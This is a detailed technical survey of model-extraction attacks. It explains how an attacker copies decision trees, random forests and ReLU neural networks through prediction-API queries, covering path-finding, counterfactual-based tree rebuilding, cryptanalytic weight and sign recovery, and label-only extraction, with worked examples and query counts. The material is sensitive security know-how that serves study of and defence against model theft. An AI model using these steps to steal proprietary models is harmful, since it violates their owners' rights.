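2. Find the parities with the larger weights. To do this, group the parities by which of the first few features they include. Pairs of queries that differ only in those features give an estimate of the sum of the squared weights in each group. Discard groups whose sum is too small and subdivide the others, using one more feature each time.
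3. Estimate the remaining weights from random queries.
4. Add up the weighted parities. The copy returns +1 if the sum is positive and −1 if it is negative.

The squares of all the weights add up to 1, so few groups survive at any stage of step 2, and the total number of queries is polynomial in d, m and 1/ε. But for a tree with 26 leaves and an allowed error of 1%, the attacker has to detect weights of about 0.0004, which takes nearly seven million random labels. Most trees probably need fewer labels than that, though path-finding needed only 1,150 queries to copy the 26-leaf German Credit tree, which wasn't restricted to yes-or-no features.

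Exact copies are harder to learn from labels. Suppose a tree has 20 yes-or-no features and returns "yes" for just one of the 2²⁰ combinations. It tests the features in turn and returns "no" as soon as one has the wrong value, so it has only 21 leaves. If every leaf had a different score, path-finding would need about 21 × 20 = 420 queries. With labels alone, the attacker might have to try about a million combinations to find the "yes". A copy that always returned "no" would be wrong on fewer than one in a million uniformly random inputs, but it would be useless to someone looking for the combination that returns "yes".

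In *Adaptive Exact Learning of Decision Trees from Membership Queries*, Bshouty and Haddad-Zaknoon (2019) state that any exact method needs at least about 2^h · log d label queries for trees of depth h, where each input goes through at most h tests. They calculate that a deterministic version of Kushilevitz and Mansour's algorithm needs about 2^(18h) · log d, which is more than 10⁴³ queries at a depth of 8. Their randomised algorithm needs about 2^(2h) + 2^h · log d, leaving out smaller factors. At the same depth, the first term is about 65,000.

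Depth therefore largely determines how many queries an exact copy takes, but it is a poor guide to the number needed for an approximate copy, which depends on the number of leaves. Tramèr and colleagues' claim that unique identifiers give an exponential speedup over labels holds for exact copies of deep, narrow trees like the one with 20 tests.

### Importance-weighted learning

Chandrasekaran and colleagues tried a more practical label-only attack, using the importance-weighted algorithm of Beygelzimer and colleagues. For each new input, the algorithm requires the best alternative model that labels it differently from the current model, and it always queries the input if the alternative fits nearly as well. Finding the best alternative tree would be hard, so Chandrasekaran and colleagues instead modify the current tree to give the input a different label, trying each possible label and keeping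 the version that fits best.

They drew their inputs at random from the whole input space and compared the results with path-finding:

| Data set | Path-finding queries | Label-only queries | Target's accuracy | Copy's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census (Adult) | 18,323 | 244,188 | 81.2% | 80.2% |
| Steak survey | 5,205 | 1,334 | 52.1% | 73.1% |
| Iris | 246 | 361 | 86.8% | 89.4% |
| Happiness survey (GSS) | 18,907 | 254,892 | 79.0% | 79.3% |

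On the two larger data sets, the label-only attack took about 13 times as many queries as path-finding. One reason may be how the algorithm handles small leaves. If the alternative tree only relabels the leaf containing the new input, and that leaf covers 1% of inputs, the two trees' error rates can differ by at most about one percentage point. With the example constants from Chandrasekaran and colleagues, the algorithm treats a difference that small as a near tie until it has processed more than a million inputs. For a tree with a hundred leaves of similar size, it would query almost every input it drew and save very few queries compared with random sampling.

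The table also doesn't show how closely the copies matched their targets, because it reports accuracy on the test data instead of agreement with the target. Two census models with accuracies of 81.2% and 80.2% could agree on 61% to 99% of inputs. The steak result is odd, since a copy trained only on the target's answers has no obvious way to be 21 points more accurate than the target. If the figures are correct, the two disagree on at least 21% of the test data. If the last column shows agreement instead, they disagree on about 27%. In either case, the 1,334 queries did not produce a close copy, so they can't fairly be compared with the 5,205 queries for path-finding.

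### Rebuilding a tree from counterfactuals

The nearest counterfactual is the closest input that would get a different decision. It reveals the direction of a linear model's weights, but for a tree it reveals a threshold, because it lies just across the edge of a region with a different label.

Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025), in *From Counterfactuals to Trees*, use this in an attack that repeatedly cuts the input space into smaller boxes:

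1. Start with a single box that contains the whole input space.
2. Query the centre of the box and ask for the nearest input inside the box with a different label.
3. If there is one, note which features changed and cut the box at their new values.
4. If there isn't, the whole box has the same label. Record it as a leaf of the copy.
5. Repeat from step 2 for each remaining box.

In an example with two features that each range from 0 to 1, the first query is (0.5, 0.5) and its counterfactual is (0.5, 0.4), so the attacker splits the space where the second feature equals 0.4. In the upper box, the attacker finds a threshold at 0.7 on the first feature from the next counterfactual. Each threshold is exact and takes one query to find, whereas binary search takes ten queries to reach a precision of 0.001.

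When the attack ends, the attacker knows that each box contains only one label, so the copy matches the target on every possible input. Few attacks on any kind of model can guarantee this. However, the guarantee depends on an unusually helpful interface, because the service must find the nearest counterfactual, not just a close one, and let the customer restrict the search to a box. If the service used a method that sometimes missed counterfactuals, an empty answer would not prove that the box contained only one label.

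The number of queries depends on how the thresholds are arranged. If feature i has sᵢ thresholds, extending every threshold across the input space divides the space into (s₁ + 1) · (s₂ + 1) · … cells. In the worst case, the attacker ends up with a separate box for every cell. Producing N boxes takes N − 1 cuts at one query each, and confirming the boxes takes another N queries, for a total of 2N − 1.

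Khouna and colleagues compare this worst case with the number of queries that an attacker who already knew the tree would need to verify it. The ratio between the two is called the competitive ratio, a measure from the study of problems such as mapping an unknown building with a robot. For a tree with n thresholds, the informed attacker needs at least 2n + 1 queries, so the ratio is

(2 · (s₁ + 1) · (s₂ + 1) · … − 1) / (2n + 1).

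Suppose a lender refuses everyone with a low income, refers younger applicants with high incomes to a member of staff, and approves older applicants with high incomes. An attacker who knows this can cut the space by income first and then cut only the high-income box by age. That takes five queries, two to find the thresholds and three to confirm the boxes. An attacker who happens to find the age threshold first cuts the whole space by age and then has to find the income threshold in both halves. That takes seven queries, three to find the thresholds and four to confirm the boxes, which is 7/5 as many.

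The ratio rises quickly with the number of features. For ten features with one threshold each, it is 2,047/21, or about 97. Khouna and colleagues prove that no attack that divides the space this way can guarantee a better ratio, whichever point in each box it queries.

In experiments by Khouna and colleagues on five public data sets, their attack usually needed orders of magnitude fewer queries than path-finding to copy a tree exactly. The gap was smaller for large trees trained on the two data sets with the most features (41 and 43), which fits the formula. Path-finding was at some disadvantage because they set its precision to 0.00001, which requires about 17 halvings per threshold on a range of width 1. The attacks also rely on different information, since path-finding needs an identifier for each leaf and the newer attack needs the service to solve an optimisation problem for every query.

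Khouna and colleagues' attack reached higher agreement at every query budget than two earlier attacks that train a copy on labels and counterfactuals. The earlier attacks usually did better with counterfactuals from an approximate method than with the nearest ones, probably because the approximate ones were more varied and did not all lie along the boundary. The nearest counterfactuals therefore help an attacker more than approximate ones only if the attack uses the fact that no closer counterfactual exists.

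### Forests

A random forest combines the predictions of many trees, each trained on a different sample of the data. Tramèr and colleagues suspected that forests would resist extraction and that attackers would get only coarse approximations, but they did not test this. Their suspicion was reasonable because a forest's answer depends on a combination of leaves, one from each tree, and there can be far more combinations than leaves. Path-finding, which looks for the leaves of a single tree, doesn't extend to forests.

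The counterfactual attack does carry over, because it never uses the target's internal structure. A forest also divides the input space into boxes with edges parallel to the axes, so a single large tree can always reproduce its labels. Khouna and colleagues copied forests trained on COMPAS, a data set about criminal reoffending, and every copy was exact:

| Trees in the forest | Tests and leaves in total (average) | Queries (average) |
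|---|---|---|
| 5 | 487 | 74 |
| 25 | 4,569 | 139 |
| 50 | 9,151 | 148 |
| 75 | 5,691 | 95 |
| 100 | 6,855 | 130 |

Across the experiments on this data set, doubling the size of a forest increased the number of queries by only about 30%. Most of a large forest's structure was redundant. One forest with over 9,000 tests and leaves took 148 queries. Every query either cuts a box or confirms one, so fewer than 148 boxes were enough to describe that forest.

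These results show that combining trees does not by itself protect a model, but they come from an easy case. The COMPAS data has only five features, three of them yes-or-no, which limits how complicated the boundaries can be. The two earlier counterfactual attacks also reached between 98% and 100% test agreement on the same forests, with 3,000 queries each. The worst-case formula multiplies the thresholds of all the features together, so a forest trained on 40 features could require far more queries to copy exactly. Khouna and colleagues did not attack forests on their larger data sets.

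It is still less clear whether forests resist attackers who see only labels. Chandrasekaran and colleagues describe an attack that extends importance-weighted learning to forests, but they report no results for it. The attacker builds an alternative forest that gives an input the opposite label by changing the votes of just enough trees to reverse the majority. If 60 of 100 trees vote yes, 11 have to change. There are more than 300 billion ways to choose those 11, so Chandrasekaran and colleagues suggest trying random choices and keeping the one that best fits the earlier answers.

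## ReLU networks that return numbers

A random forest cuts the input space into boxes and returns the same answer everywhere in a box. A network of ReLU neurons also cuts the space into regions with flat sides, but within each region its output follows a linear formula, such as 4x₁ + 2x₂ + 1. Each neuron outputs either zero or its total, so until a neuron switches between the two, the network only multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers and adds up the results. Where a neuron switches, the formula changes and the output's graph bends. Such a function is called piecewise linear, and cryptographers call the inputs at its bends critical points.

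The inputs at which a neuron switches make up its activation boundary. For a neuron in the first hidden layer, with weights w and bias b, the boundary is the flat surface

w · x + b = 0.

This equation also describes the decision boundary of a linear classifier, so an attacker who locates the surface learns the neuron's weights and bias up to a common factor. The attacker can rebuild the network by repeating this for each neuron, without the numerical search that sometimes got stuck on smooth networks.

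The attacker recovers a neuron's weights in two parts, the signature and the sign. The signature gives the weights as ratios, (1, w₂/w₁, w₃/w₁, …). The sign determines which side of the boundary the neuron is active on. A neuron with weights (2, 4) and bias −2 has the same signature and boundary as one with weights (−2, −4) and bias 2, but the two are active on opposite sides.

### A network with two neurons

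Take a target with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output:

f(x₁, x₂) = 3 · ReLU(2x₁ + 4x₂ − 2) + 2 · ReLU(−x₁ + x₂ + 3) + 1.

The attacker knows this layout but none of the nine numbers. They first look for bends along the line x₂ = 0. At x₁ = 0 the output is 7, and a second query nearby shows that it falls by 2 per unit. At x₁ = 4 the output is 19 and rises by 6 per unit. If there were only one bend in between, the lines 7 − 2x₁ and 6x₁ − 5 would meet there, at x₁ = 1.5, and the output would be 4. A query at x₁ = 1.5 returns 7, so there must be more than one bend.

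The attacker therefore splits the range at x₁ = 2, where the output is 9 and rises by 4 per unit. The lines on the left now meet at x₁ = 1 and those on the right at x₁ = 3, and queries at both points return the predicted outputs. Jagielski and colleagues introduced this shortcut of intersecting two lines. It locates the bend to more than 20 bits with five queries, while repeated halving needs more queries for every extra digit of precision.

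At each bend, the attacker measures how much the slope changes when they move along one input, along the other, and along both at once:

| Bend | Change along x₁ | Change along x₂ | Change along both |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| (3, 0) | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The neuron that doesn't switch contributes the same slope on both sides of the bend, so the change in slope is the size of the switching neuron's weight multiplied by its output weight. Dividing one change by another removes the output weight. In the first row, 12/6 = 2, and the two changes add up when the attacker moves along both inputs, so the weights have the same sign and the signature is (1, 2). In the second row, the changes are equal in size and cancel when the attacker does this, so the signature is (1, −1). Since a neuron's total is zero at its bend, the matching biases are −1 and −3.

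The attacker now has the totals x₁ + 2x₂ − 1 and x₁ − x₂ − 3, but doesn't know whether each neuron is on when its total is positive or when it is negative. Both totals are zero at (7/3, −2/3), where the output is 1. From there the attacker changes one total at a time:

| Query | First total | Second total | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (8/3, −1/3) | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| (2, −1) | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| (3, −1) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
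| (5/3, −1/3) | 0 | −1 | 3 |

The first neuron affects the output only when its total is positive, so its sign is right. The second does so only when its total is negative, so the attacker reverses it to −x₁ + x₂ + 3. The same answers give the output layer. The output is 1 with both neurons off, and it rises by 6 for one unit of the first neuron and by 2 for one unit of the second. The copy is

6 · ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ − 1) + 2 · ReLU(−x₁ + x₂ + 3) + 1.

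It halves the weights going into the first neuron and doubles the one coming out, a harmless rescaling.

### What one hidden layer costs

Milli and others had described this approach in 2018 for interfaces that return gradients. Jagielski and colleagues made it work with ordinary numeric outputs by estimating each gradient from neighbouring queries. They attacked networks that recognised handwritten digits in 784-pixel pictures. Copying a network with 12,500 parameters took about 150,000 queries, and the copy gave the same label as the original on all 10,000 test pictures. Copying one with 100,000 parameters took 1.2 million queries, and the copy differed on two pictures. Both attacks used about 12 queries per parameter. Almost all the parameters are weights into the hidden layer, and each has to be recovered from a separate slope change, so the number of queries grows in proportion to the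 number of inputs times the number of hidden neurons.

About one slope measurement in 10,000 went badly wrong. The attacker uses the weights to calculate the bias, so such an error also makes the bias wrong, which affects the neuron's output on every input. One copy of a network with 128 hidden neurons agreed with its target only 80% of the time. Jagielski and colleagues repaired such copies by keeping the recovered weights fixed and training only the hidden biases and the output layer to match the target's outputs. This raised the agreement to 99.75%. With the same repair, a copy of a 400,000-parameter network reached 99.31% on test pictures after 4.8 million queries, which is still 12 per parameter.

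Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov made the attack more precise and extended it to deeper networks in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*. They compare outputs instead of labels, and call a copy (ε, δ)-functionally equivalent to its target if the two outputs differ by at most ε on all but a fraction δ of inputs. When δ = 0, ε bounds the error on every input in the tested range. The following table gives that bound for some of their targets, all with a single output. It also includes their reruns of the previous attack and of a method by Rolnick and Körding that was designed for deeper networks.

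| Neurons in each hidden layer | Parameters | Attack | Queries | Queries per parameter | Largest output error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 25,120 | Jagielski and colleagues | 301,000 | 12 | 23 |
| 32 | 25,120 | Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov | 602,000 | 24 | 6 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 128 | 100,480 | Jagielski and colleagues | 1.2 million | 12 | 34 |
| 128 | 100,480 | Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov | 3.0 million | 30 | 4 × 10⁻⁸ |
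| 10, 10 | 210 | Rolnick and Körding | 4.2 million | 20,000 | 0.09 |
| 10, 10 | 210 | Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov | 65,500 | 310 | 4 × 10⁻¹² |
| 20, 10, 10 | 1,110 | Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov | 228,000 | 210 | 9 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 40, 20 | 4,020 | Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov | 371,000 | 92 | 7 × 10⁻¹³ |

The errors of 23 and 34 are surprising given the near-perfect label agreement. Jagielski and colleagues had reported an average weight error of less than a millionth. In these reruns the worst single weight was off by about 0.3, though a few bad weights barely change an average.

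Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov claim that their attack needs 100 times fewer queries than earlier work. That is fair for networks with two hidden layers. In one case their attack used 64 times fewer queries than Rolnick and Körding's, and in another Rolnick and Körding's method failed after 2²⁵ queries, about 240 times as many as the new attack used. With one hidden layer, however, the new attack used two to two and a half times as many queries as the earlier attack by Jagielski and colleagues. *Beyond Scalar Probes* (Abad, Carlet and colleagues, 2026) repeats the factor of 100 as a comparison with Jagielski and colleagues, which the table contradicts.

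The ReLU targets took 24 to 30 queries per parameter, while the smooth networks that Tramèr and colleagues copied in 2016 took between one and five. This is partly because each query to a ReLU target returned one number, whereas each query to the smooth census network returned four. At five queries per parameter, the census network returned 20 numbers per parameter, not many fewer than the 24 to 30 from the ReLU targets.

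The two attacks also had different aims. Tramèr and colleagues fitted a copy until its outputs were close to the target's, which doesn't force the weights to match. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov recovered every weight of the 100,480-parameter network, apart from the harmless scaling, to within about 1.4 × 10⁻⁹, or about 30 bits per weight. A 64-bit output can carry up to 53 bits, so in principle one query per parameter would have been more than enough. The attack uses more queries because it compares neighbouring inputs, whose outputs share most of their digits.

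Reaching this standard by training is hard with any number of queries. Even when Jagielski and colleagues trained copies of their clothing classifier with the target's starting weights and the same order of examples, the copies agreed with the target on at most 93.7% of test pictures. Tiny differences in how the graphics processor rounded its sums were enough to make a copy diverge from the target.

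### Deeper layers

In a network with several hidden layers, a line through the input space crosses bends from all of them, and a single bend doesn't show which layer it came from. However, a first-layer neuron has a flat activation boundary, so any two bends on it give the same signature. A deeper neuron receives the outputs of earlier neurons, so its boundary changes direction wherever it crosses one of theirs, and two bends on it usually give different signatures. The attacker therefore collects many bends, works out a signature for each as if it belonged to the first layer, and keeps the signatures that recur.

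After working out the signs, the attacker can calculate the first layer's outputs for any input. The rest of the target is then a network with one layer fewer. The attacker knows this network's inputs but can't change one while holding the others fixed, the way they could with x₁ and x₂. Instead, they move the original input slightly in many random directions, calculate how the known layers' outputs change, and solve linear equations for the next neuron's weights.

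Even then, each bend yields only part of the signature. About half of the earlier neurons are off at any given point, so the weights on their outputs have no effect there. Suppose one bend gives (1, 2, ?, 4) and another gives (?, 1, 3, 2). Doubling the second makes it match the first wherever both values are known, so the attacker merges them into (1, 2, 6, 4). The match is also evidence that both bends belong to the same neuron. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) describes attackers still working this way, collecting more bends and regrouping them when they find gaps in a signature.

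Small errors grow from layer to layer. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov found that an error of 10⁻⁶ in the first layer became 10⁻⁴ in the second, which could make the third impossible to recover. To correct this, they used the unfinished copy to calculate where a neuron should switch, searched for the true bend near each predicted point, and solved for the weights again from the corrected points. This reduced the relative error in a layer's weights from about 3 × 10⁻⁵ to 3 × 10⁻¹¹.

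### The sign problem

In the two-neuron example, the attacker found the signs by changing one total at a time. This is rarely possible deep inside a network. A neuron that is off outputs zero however its total changes, so each layer can remove some of the directions in which the attacker can move the next one. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues, 2023) measured this in an image classifier with 3,072 inputs and eight hidden layers of 256 neurons. Around a typical input, an attacker could move the first layer's outputs in 127 independent directions, the second layer's in 80, and those of the fourth and later layers in 68. The attacker would need 256 directions to be able to change each of a layer's 256 totals separately.

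Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov resorted to trying every combination of signs in a layer. For each combination, they checked whether known bends of a neuron in the next layer fitted a single linear equation, as they must if the signs are right. The number of queries stays manageable, but the computation doubles with each neuron added to the layer, which is why their deeper targets were so small. A layer of 20 neurons has about a million combinations, and one of 256 has about 10⁷⁷.

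Canales-Martínez and colleagues replaced the search with methods whose running time grows only polynomially. For most layers they use what they call a neuron wiggle:

1. Start from an input at which the neuron is about to switch.
2. Choose the small step that changes this neuron's total the most. Its direction depends on the signature but not on the sign.
3. Query the starting point and one step either way.
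4. Take the side where the output changes more as the side on which the neuron is on, since a neuron that is off blocks its own contribution.
5. Repeat from other starting points and take a majority vote.

The attacker needs the vote because each step also changes the other neurons. Suppose a step that turns the target neuron on makes it add 3 to the output. If the other neurons add 1 for that step and subtract 1 for a step the other way, the output changes by 4 and 1, and the attacker picks the correct side. If the others instead subtract 2 and add 2, the output changes by 1 and 2, and the attacker picks the wrong side. A neuron's effect on the output varies between starting points because different later neurons are on, so most votes should be correct.

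This variation disappears in the last hidden layer, where every neuron has a fixed output weight. If that weight is small, the vote can be wrong no matter how often the attacker repeats it. For this layer, Canales-Martínez and colleagues use the fixed weights to set up linear equations and solve for all the signs at once. For the first two layers, they also have a faster method that needs 257 queries for 256 neurons.

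They tested the methods on the image classifier, which has 1.25 million parameters. In the five layers that depended on the wiggle, each neuron takes 600 queries, three at each of 200 starting points. These layers have 256 neurons each, so they take 768,000 queries in total. The other three layers add very little, so finding the signs takes about 0.6 queries per parameter, not counting queries that check for accidental switches. The computation took about half an hour on 256 processor cores. The vote was wrong for three of the 1,280 neurons in the five layers. All three votes were close (one was 105 to 95), so an attacker would know which neurons to test again.

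This was a large advance in one step of the attack. Canales-Martínez and colleagues assumed that the attacker already had every signature, so they did not extract a copy of the network, and there is no figure for how closely a copy would agree with the original.

### Whole networks

An attacker who gets a single sign wrong miscalculates the inputs to every later layer, so the few doubtful neurons matter. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks*, report that Foerster and others found that the neuron wiggle commonly fails on some neurons. Using more starting points often doesn't help, for example when two neurons have very similar weights. Foerster and others recommend trying every combination of the signs still in doubt, which is easy for 10 neurons (1,024 combinations) but infeasible for 100.

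Recovering the signatures was also difficult. If an attacker can move a layer's inputs in only 68 independent directions around a bend, that bend supplies at most 68 independent equations. When more than 68 weights are involved, infinitely many signatures fit the equations, and a standard solver returns one of them with no indication that it is wrong. In *Navigating the Deep* (2025), Liu and colleagues identified such underdetermined systems as one reason earlier attacks failed on deep networks. The usual explanation had been that depth required too much computation. They found a way to obtain enough independent equations, removed two other sources of imprecision, and improved the recovery of signs. Together, these changes gave the first end-to-end extraction that runs in polynomial time, and it worked on much deeper networks than before. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction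 Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, which attempts end-to-end extraction from labels alone, credits this line of work with showing that such extraction is feasible on trained models, as opposed to networks with random weights.

### Other neurons and fuller outputs

Most of these attacks rely on a ReLU neuron outputting zero when its total is negative. A PReLU neuron instead multiplies negative totals by a slope s, which the network learns in training and is usually between 0 and 1. The network is still piecewise linear and bends where a neuron switches, so Chen and colleagues could recover signatures in much the same way. The older sign methods work less well because the neuron now affects the output on both sides of the boundary. Changing one total at a time no longer leaves the output unchanged on one side, and the two sides of a wiggle are harder to tell apart.

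Chen and colleagues exploited the leak. One of their methods recovers a neuron's sign and slope together by comparing the network's linear formulas on the two sides of a bend. Suppose the output changes by 4 for each unit of the neuron's total on one side and by 1 on the other. The slope s is the smaller change divided by the larger, or 0.25, and since s is less than 1, the side with the larger change must be the positive one.

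They also attacked interfaces that return only the few highest probabilities. The log-ratios of these probabilities are differences between logits, as in softmax regression, and are also piecewise linear. The number of probabilities returned did not significantly affect the attacks. Their targets included networks trained on handwritten digits, and each attack ran on a single processor core in a practical time. They also found that none of the methods for recovering signatures from slope changes works when a layer is much wider than the one before it, a limit that applies to the ReLU attacks too. Canales-Martínez and colleagues had recovered signs in layers twice as wide as the input, but only by assuming the signatures were already known.

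Abad and colleagues improved the signatures without using any more queries. Earlier attacks looked at one output at a time, although an interface with ten classes usually returns ten numbers. When a neuron switches, the slopes of all ten change in proportion to the same list of weights. If one output's slopes change by (6, 12), another's might change by (−3, −6) and a third's by (1, 2). In matrix form, the changes are

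Δ = c rᵀ,

where r holds the neuron's weights and c holds its effect on each output. With rounding errors, the rows of Δ no longer match exactly, and the attacker can look for the single direction that fits them all best. The gain in accuracy was clearest with 32-bit arithmetic. When the neuron is in the last hidden layer, c also reveals the ratios of its output weights, but Abad and colleagues concede that this doesn't directly strengthen a complete attack.

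*Extraction meets Distillation* (October 2026) tests repairing an imperfect extraction by training, with the recovered weight directions held fixed. On two small artificial targets, the copies agreed with the target on 98.9% to 99.9% of 5,000 fresh inputs. On two image classifiers, agreement was only 56% and 58%, though still higher than with training alone. The software read the target's gradients, its hidden activations and in places its true weights, which an attacker limited to a prediction interface could not do. A count of its label queries would therefore be a poor guide to how many a real attack would need.

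### Networks that hide their bends

No attack of this kind can work on every network. Jagielski and colleagues proved this with a construction whose building block is

T(x) = ReLU(x − a) + ReLU(x − b) − 2 · ReLU(x − (a + b)/2).

This function is zero everywhere except between a and b, where it rises to a peak and then falls. A network can apply a separate function of this kind, with a peak of height 1, to each of k inputs, add the results, subtract k − 1, and pass the total through one more ReLU neuron. The output is zero unless all k inputs are close to their peaks. Everywhere else the final neuron is off, so the bends of the 3k neurons before it don't show in the output.

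If each input can take p values, there are about pᵏ places where the peak might be, and a query that returns zero rules out only one of them. Extraction therefore takes on the order of pᵏ queries, even with logits. With 256 levels of brightness per pixel and k = 10, the network has 31 hidden neurons and the attacker might need 10²⁴ queries. As with the decision tree that returns "yes" for a single combination, a copy that always returned zero would agree with this network almost everywhere. The result therefore rules out guaranteeing functional equivalence, but not obtaining a close copy.

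The same building block shows why checking a finished copy is NP-hard. If each input is 0 or 1, a weighted sum of the inputs adds up some subset of the weights. With the peak placed at a chosen total, the network returns a nonzero value only if some subset adds up to exactly that total. Anyone who could always tell this network from one that returns only zero could therefore solve the subset-sum problem, which is NP-hard.

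Another hardness result is less relevant here. Blum and Rivest showed in the early 1990s that deciding whether a three-neuron network can fit a given set of inputs and outputs is NP-complete. Canales-Martínez and colleagues point out that this result applies to someone who has to work with the examples they are given. An attacker who chooses the queries can search for bends instead.

Some neurons in trained networks are also hard to detect, though the problem is milder. Canales-Martínez and colleagues found neurons in their image classifier that were always or almost always off, which makes their bends hard to find. One neuron that rarely switched took 684 seconds to process, compared with an average of 234 for its layer. An attacker who never sees a neuron switch can leave it out if it was always off, or absorb it into the next layer's weights if it was always on. The copy is then accurate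 everywhere except in any rare region where the neuron does switch.

### Dependence on precise numbers

The attacks measure slopes by taking very small steps, so they need outputs with many digits. Suppose the output is about 1 and the attacker moves an input by a millionth, which changes the output by about a millionth. A 64-bit number holds about 16 significant digits, so around ten digits of the change survive. A 32-bit number holds about seven, so about one digit survives. A 16-bit number holds about three, and the change disappears. Larger steps would help, but they are more likely to make a second neuron switch and spoil the measurement. Abad and colleagues ran into this problem at low precision, where their test for accidental switches missed some and two of their refinements could make the results worse.

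Depth adds to the difficulty because errors in each layer carry over to the next. Canales-Martínez and colleagues found 64-bit arithmetic sufficient for eight layers but expect considerably deeper networks to need more precision. The attacker must also be able to send any numbers as input. An image service that rounds every pixel to one of 256 levels doesn't allow steps of a millionth, and text can't be changed in small steps at all. Canales-Martínez and colleagues list text and the transformer architecture among the problems they leave open.

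The attacks should in theory also work on the convolutional networks common in image recognition, since a convolution is a fully connected layer in which many weights are zero or equal. But *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) rejects them as inapplicable to its own targets, larger convolutional models that compute with 16-bit numbers and have layers that widen.

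## ReLU networks that return only a label

The attacks in the previous section find bends in a network's numeric outputs, which an attacker can't see if the network returns only a label. But an attacker can use labels to find bends in the decision boundary, which occur wherever it crosses an activation boundary. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) reports that the researchers behind four of the main attacks on numeric outputs all described returning only the label as a defence against exact copying.

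### Where the decision boundary bends

Take the two-neuron network of the previous section, subtract 7 from its output, and let the interface return only whether the result is positive:

g(x₁, x₂) = 3 · ReLU(2x₁ + 4x₂ − 2) + 2 · ReLU(−x₁ + x₂ + 3) − 6.

Since g is piecewise linear, its decision boundary (g = 0) consists of straight pieces, in this case three:

| Neurons that are on | Formula for g | Decision boundary |
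|---|---|---|
| Second only | −2x₁ + 2x₂ | x₂ = x₁ |
| Both | 4x₁ + 14x₂ − 6 | 2x₁ + 7x₂ = 3 |
| First only | 6x₁ + 12x₂ − 12 | x₁ + 2x₂ = 2 |

The first two pieces meet at (1/3, 1/3), which lies on the first neuron's activation boundary, x₁ + 2x₂ = 1. The last two meet at (8/3, −1/3), on the second neuron's activation boundary, x₁ − x₂ = 3. A point on both a decision boundary and an activation boundary is called an intersection point.

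An intersection point reveals less than a bend in a numeric output. With numbers, the attacker saw the slope change by (6, 12) at the first neuron's bend, which gave the signature (1, 2). With labels, the attacker can measure the direction perpendicular to each piece of the boundary, (−1, 1) on one side and (2, 7) on the other, but not how steeply g rises in that direction. The signature comes from the difference between the two slopes, and each slope could be any positive multiple of its direction. Subtracting (−1, 1) from (2, 7) gives (3, 6), which is correctly a multiple of (1, 2), but subtracting it from (4, 14) gives (5, 13), which is not.

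A second intersection point on the same activation boundary is enough to determine that boundary here. Suppose the network had a third class, and its decision boundary crossed the first neuron's activation boundary at (1, 0). The line through (1/3, 1/3) and (1, 0) is x₁ + 2x₂ − 1 = 0, which gives the neuron's signature and the matching bias.

### From labels to signatures

Carlini, Chávez-Saab and others presented a general attack based on intersection points at the Eurocrypt conference in 2025. As *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* describes it, the attacker collects the points as follows:

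1. Take two random inputs with different labels and find a boundary point between them by halving.
2. Move a short distance from this point in a random direction and find a second boundary point nearby. The two points show which way the boundary runs.
3. Continue in that direction until the path leaves the boundary. The boundary has bent there, so this is an intersection point.
4. Measure the boundary's direction on each side of the bend. To do this, step off the boundary by changing one input, then find how far each of the other inputs has to change to get back to it. The distances give the direction.

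Step 4 uses most of the queries. It takes roughly one binary search per input coordinate on each side of the bend. For 784-pixel images, each intersection point took about 265,000 queries on average.

The attacker then has to work out which points belong to the same neuron. With three inputs, the decision boundary looks like a folded sheet of paper, and each neuron's activation boundary is a plane that cuts through it along a crease. Two creases from the same neuron lie in one plane, which usually isn't true of creases from different neurons. With d inputs, the creases have d − 2 dimensions and the planes have d − 1, but the test is the same. Enough creases from one neuron determine its plane and therefore its signature.

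As with numeric outputs, the attacker works one layer at a time. After recovering the first layer, they calculate where each remaining crease lies in terms of that layer's outputs and repeat the test.

To find a neuron's sign in the 2025 attack, the attacker walks along the decision boundary in both directions from an intersection point and compares how far they can go each way before a neuron in a later layer switches. The neuron is probably on in the direction with the shorter distance because, as with the neuron wiggle, a stronger effect on later layers suggests that the neuron is on. The attacker again takes a vote, using about 100 intersection points for each first-layer neuron and about 1,000 for each neuron in later layers.

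### From exponential to polynomial cost

The first attack to recover hidden layers from labels alone, by Chen, Dong and colleagues in 2024, needed many more queries. It applies to networks with a single output and relies on particular combinations of neurons being on and off. For example, if every neuron in one layer is on and only one neuron in the next layer is on, the attacker can work out that neuron's weights from the boundary's direction. The attack needs n + 1 such combinations for a network with n neurons.

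The attacker can't tell which combination applies at a given boundary point, so the attack collects several times 2ⁿ points in the hope that all the necessary ones are among them. With d inputs and a search precision of ε, the number of queries grows as

d · 2ⁿ · log₂(1/ε).

The attacker then tries every selection of n + 1 points and discards the copies that don't fit. With k hidden layers, this takes about n · 2^(n² + n + k) steps, or about 8 million for four neurons in one layer and 10⁸³ for sixteen.

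The targets therefore had only two to four hidden neurons. One had 100,489 parameters, but only because it had 25,120 inputs. Extracting it took about 107 million queries, and the copy gave the same label as the target on all one million random inputs tested. The trained targets each had two hidden neurons and distinguished two kinds of picture, such as the digits 0 and 1. The digit classifiers each had 1,573 parameters and took about 1.3 million queries to extract.

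Greater precision took relatively few extra queries, as the logarithm in the formula suggests. For a network with 2,048 inputs, searching to a precision of 10⁻¹⁴ instead of 10⁻¹² took 14% more queries and reduced the largest parameter error by a factor of about 160.

The 2025 attack replaced the exponential formula with a polynomial one, but its developers tested it on a trained network only by calculating the boundary's directions from the network's weights instead of measuring them with queries. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the test, in which the target was an image classifier with 3,072 inputs, four hidden layers and about 935,000 parameters. The developers also left out the time needed to compare all pairs of intersection points, which they estimated would take weeks for a million points.

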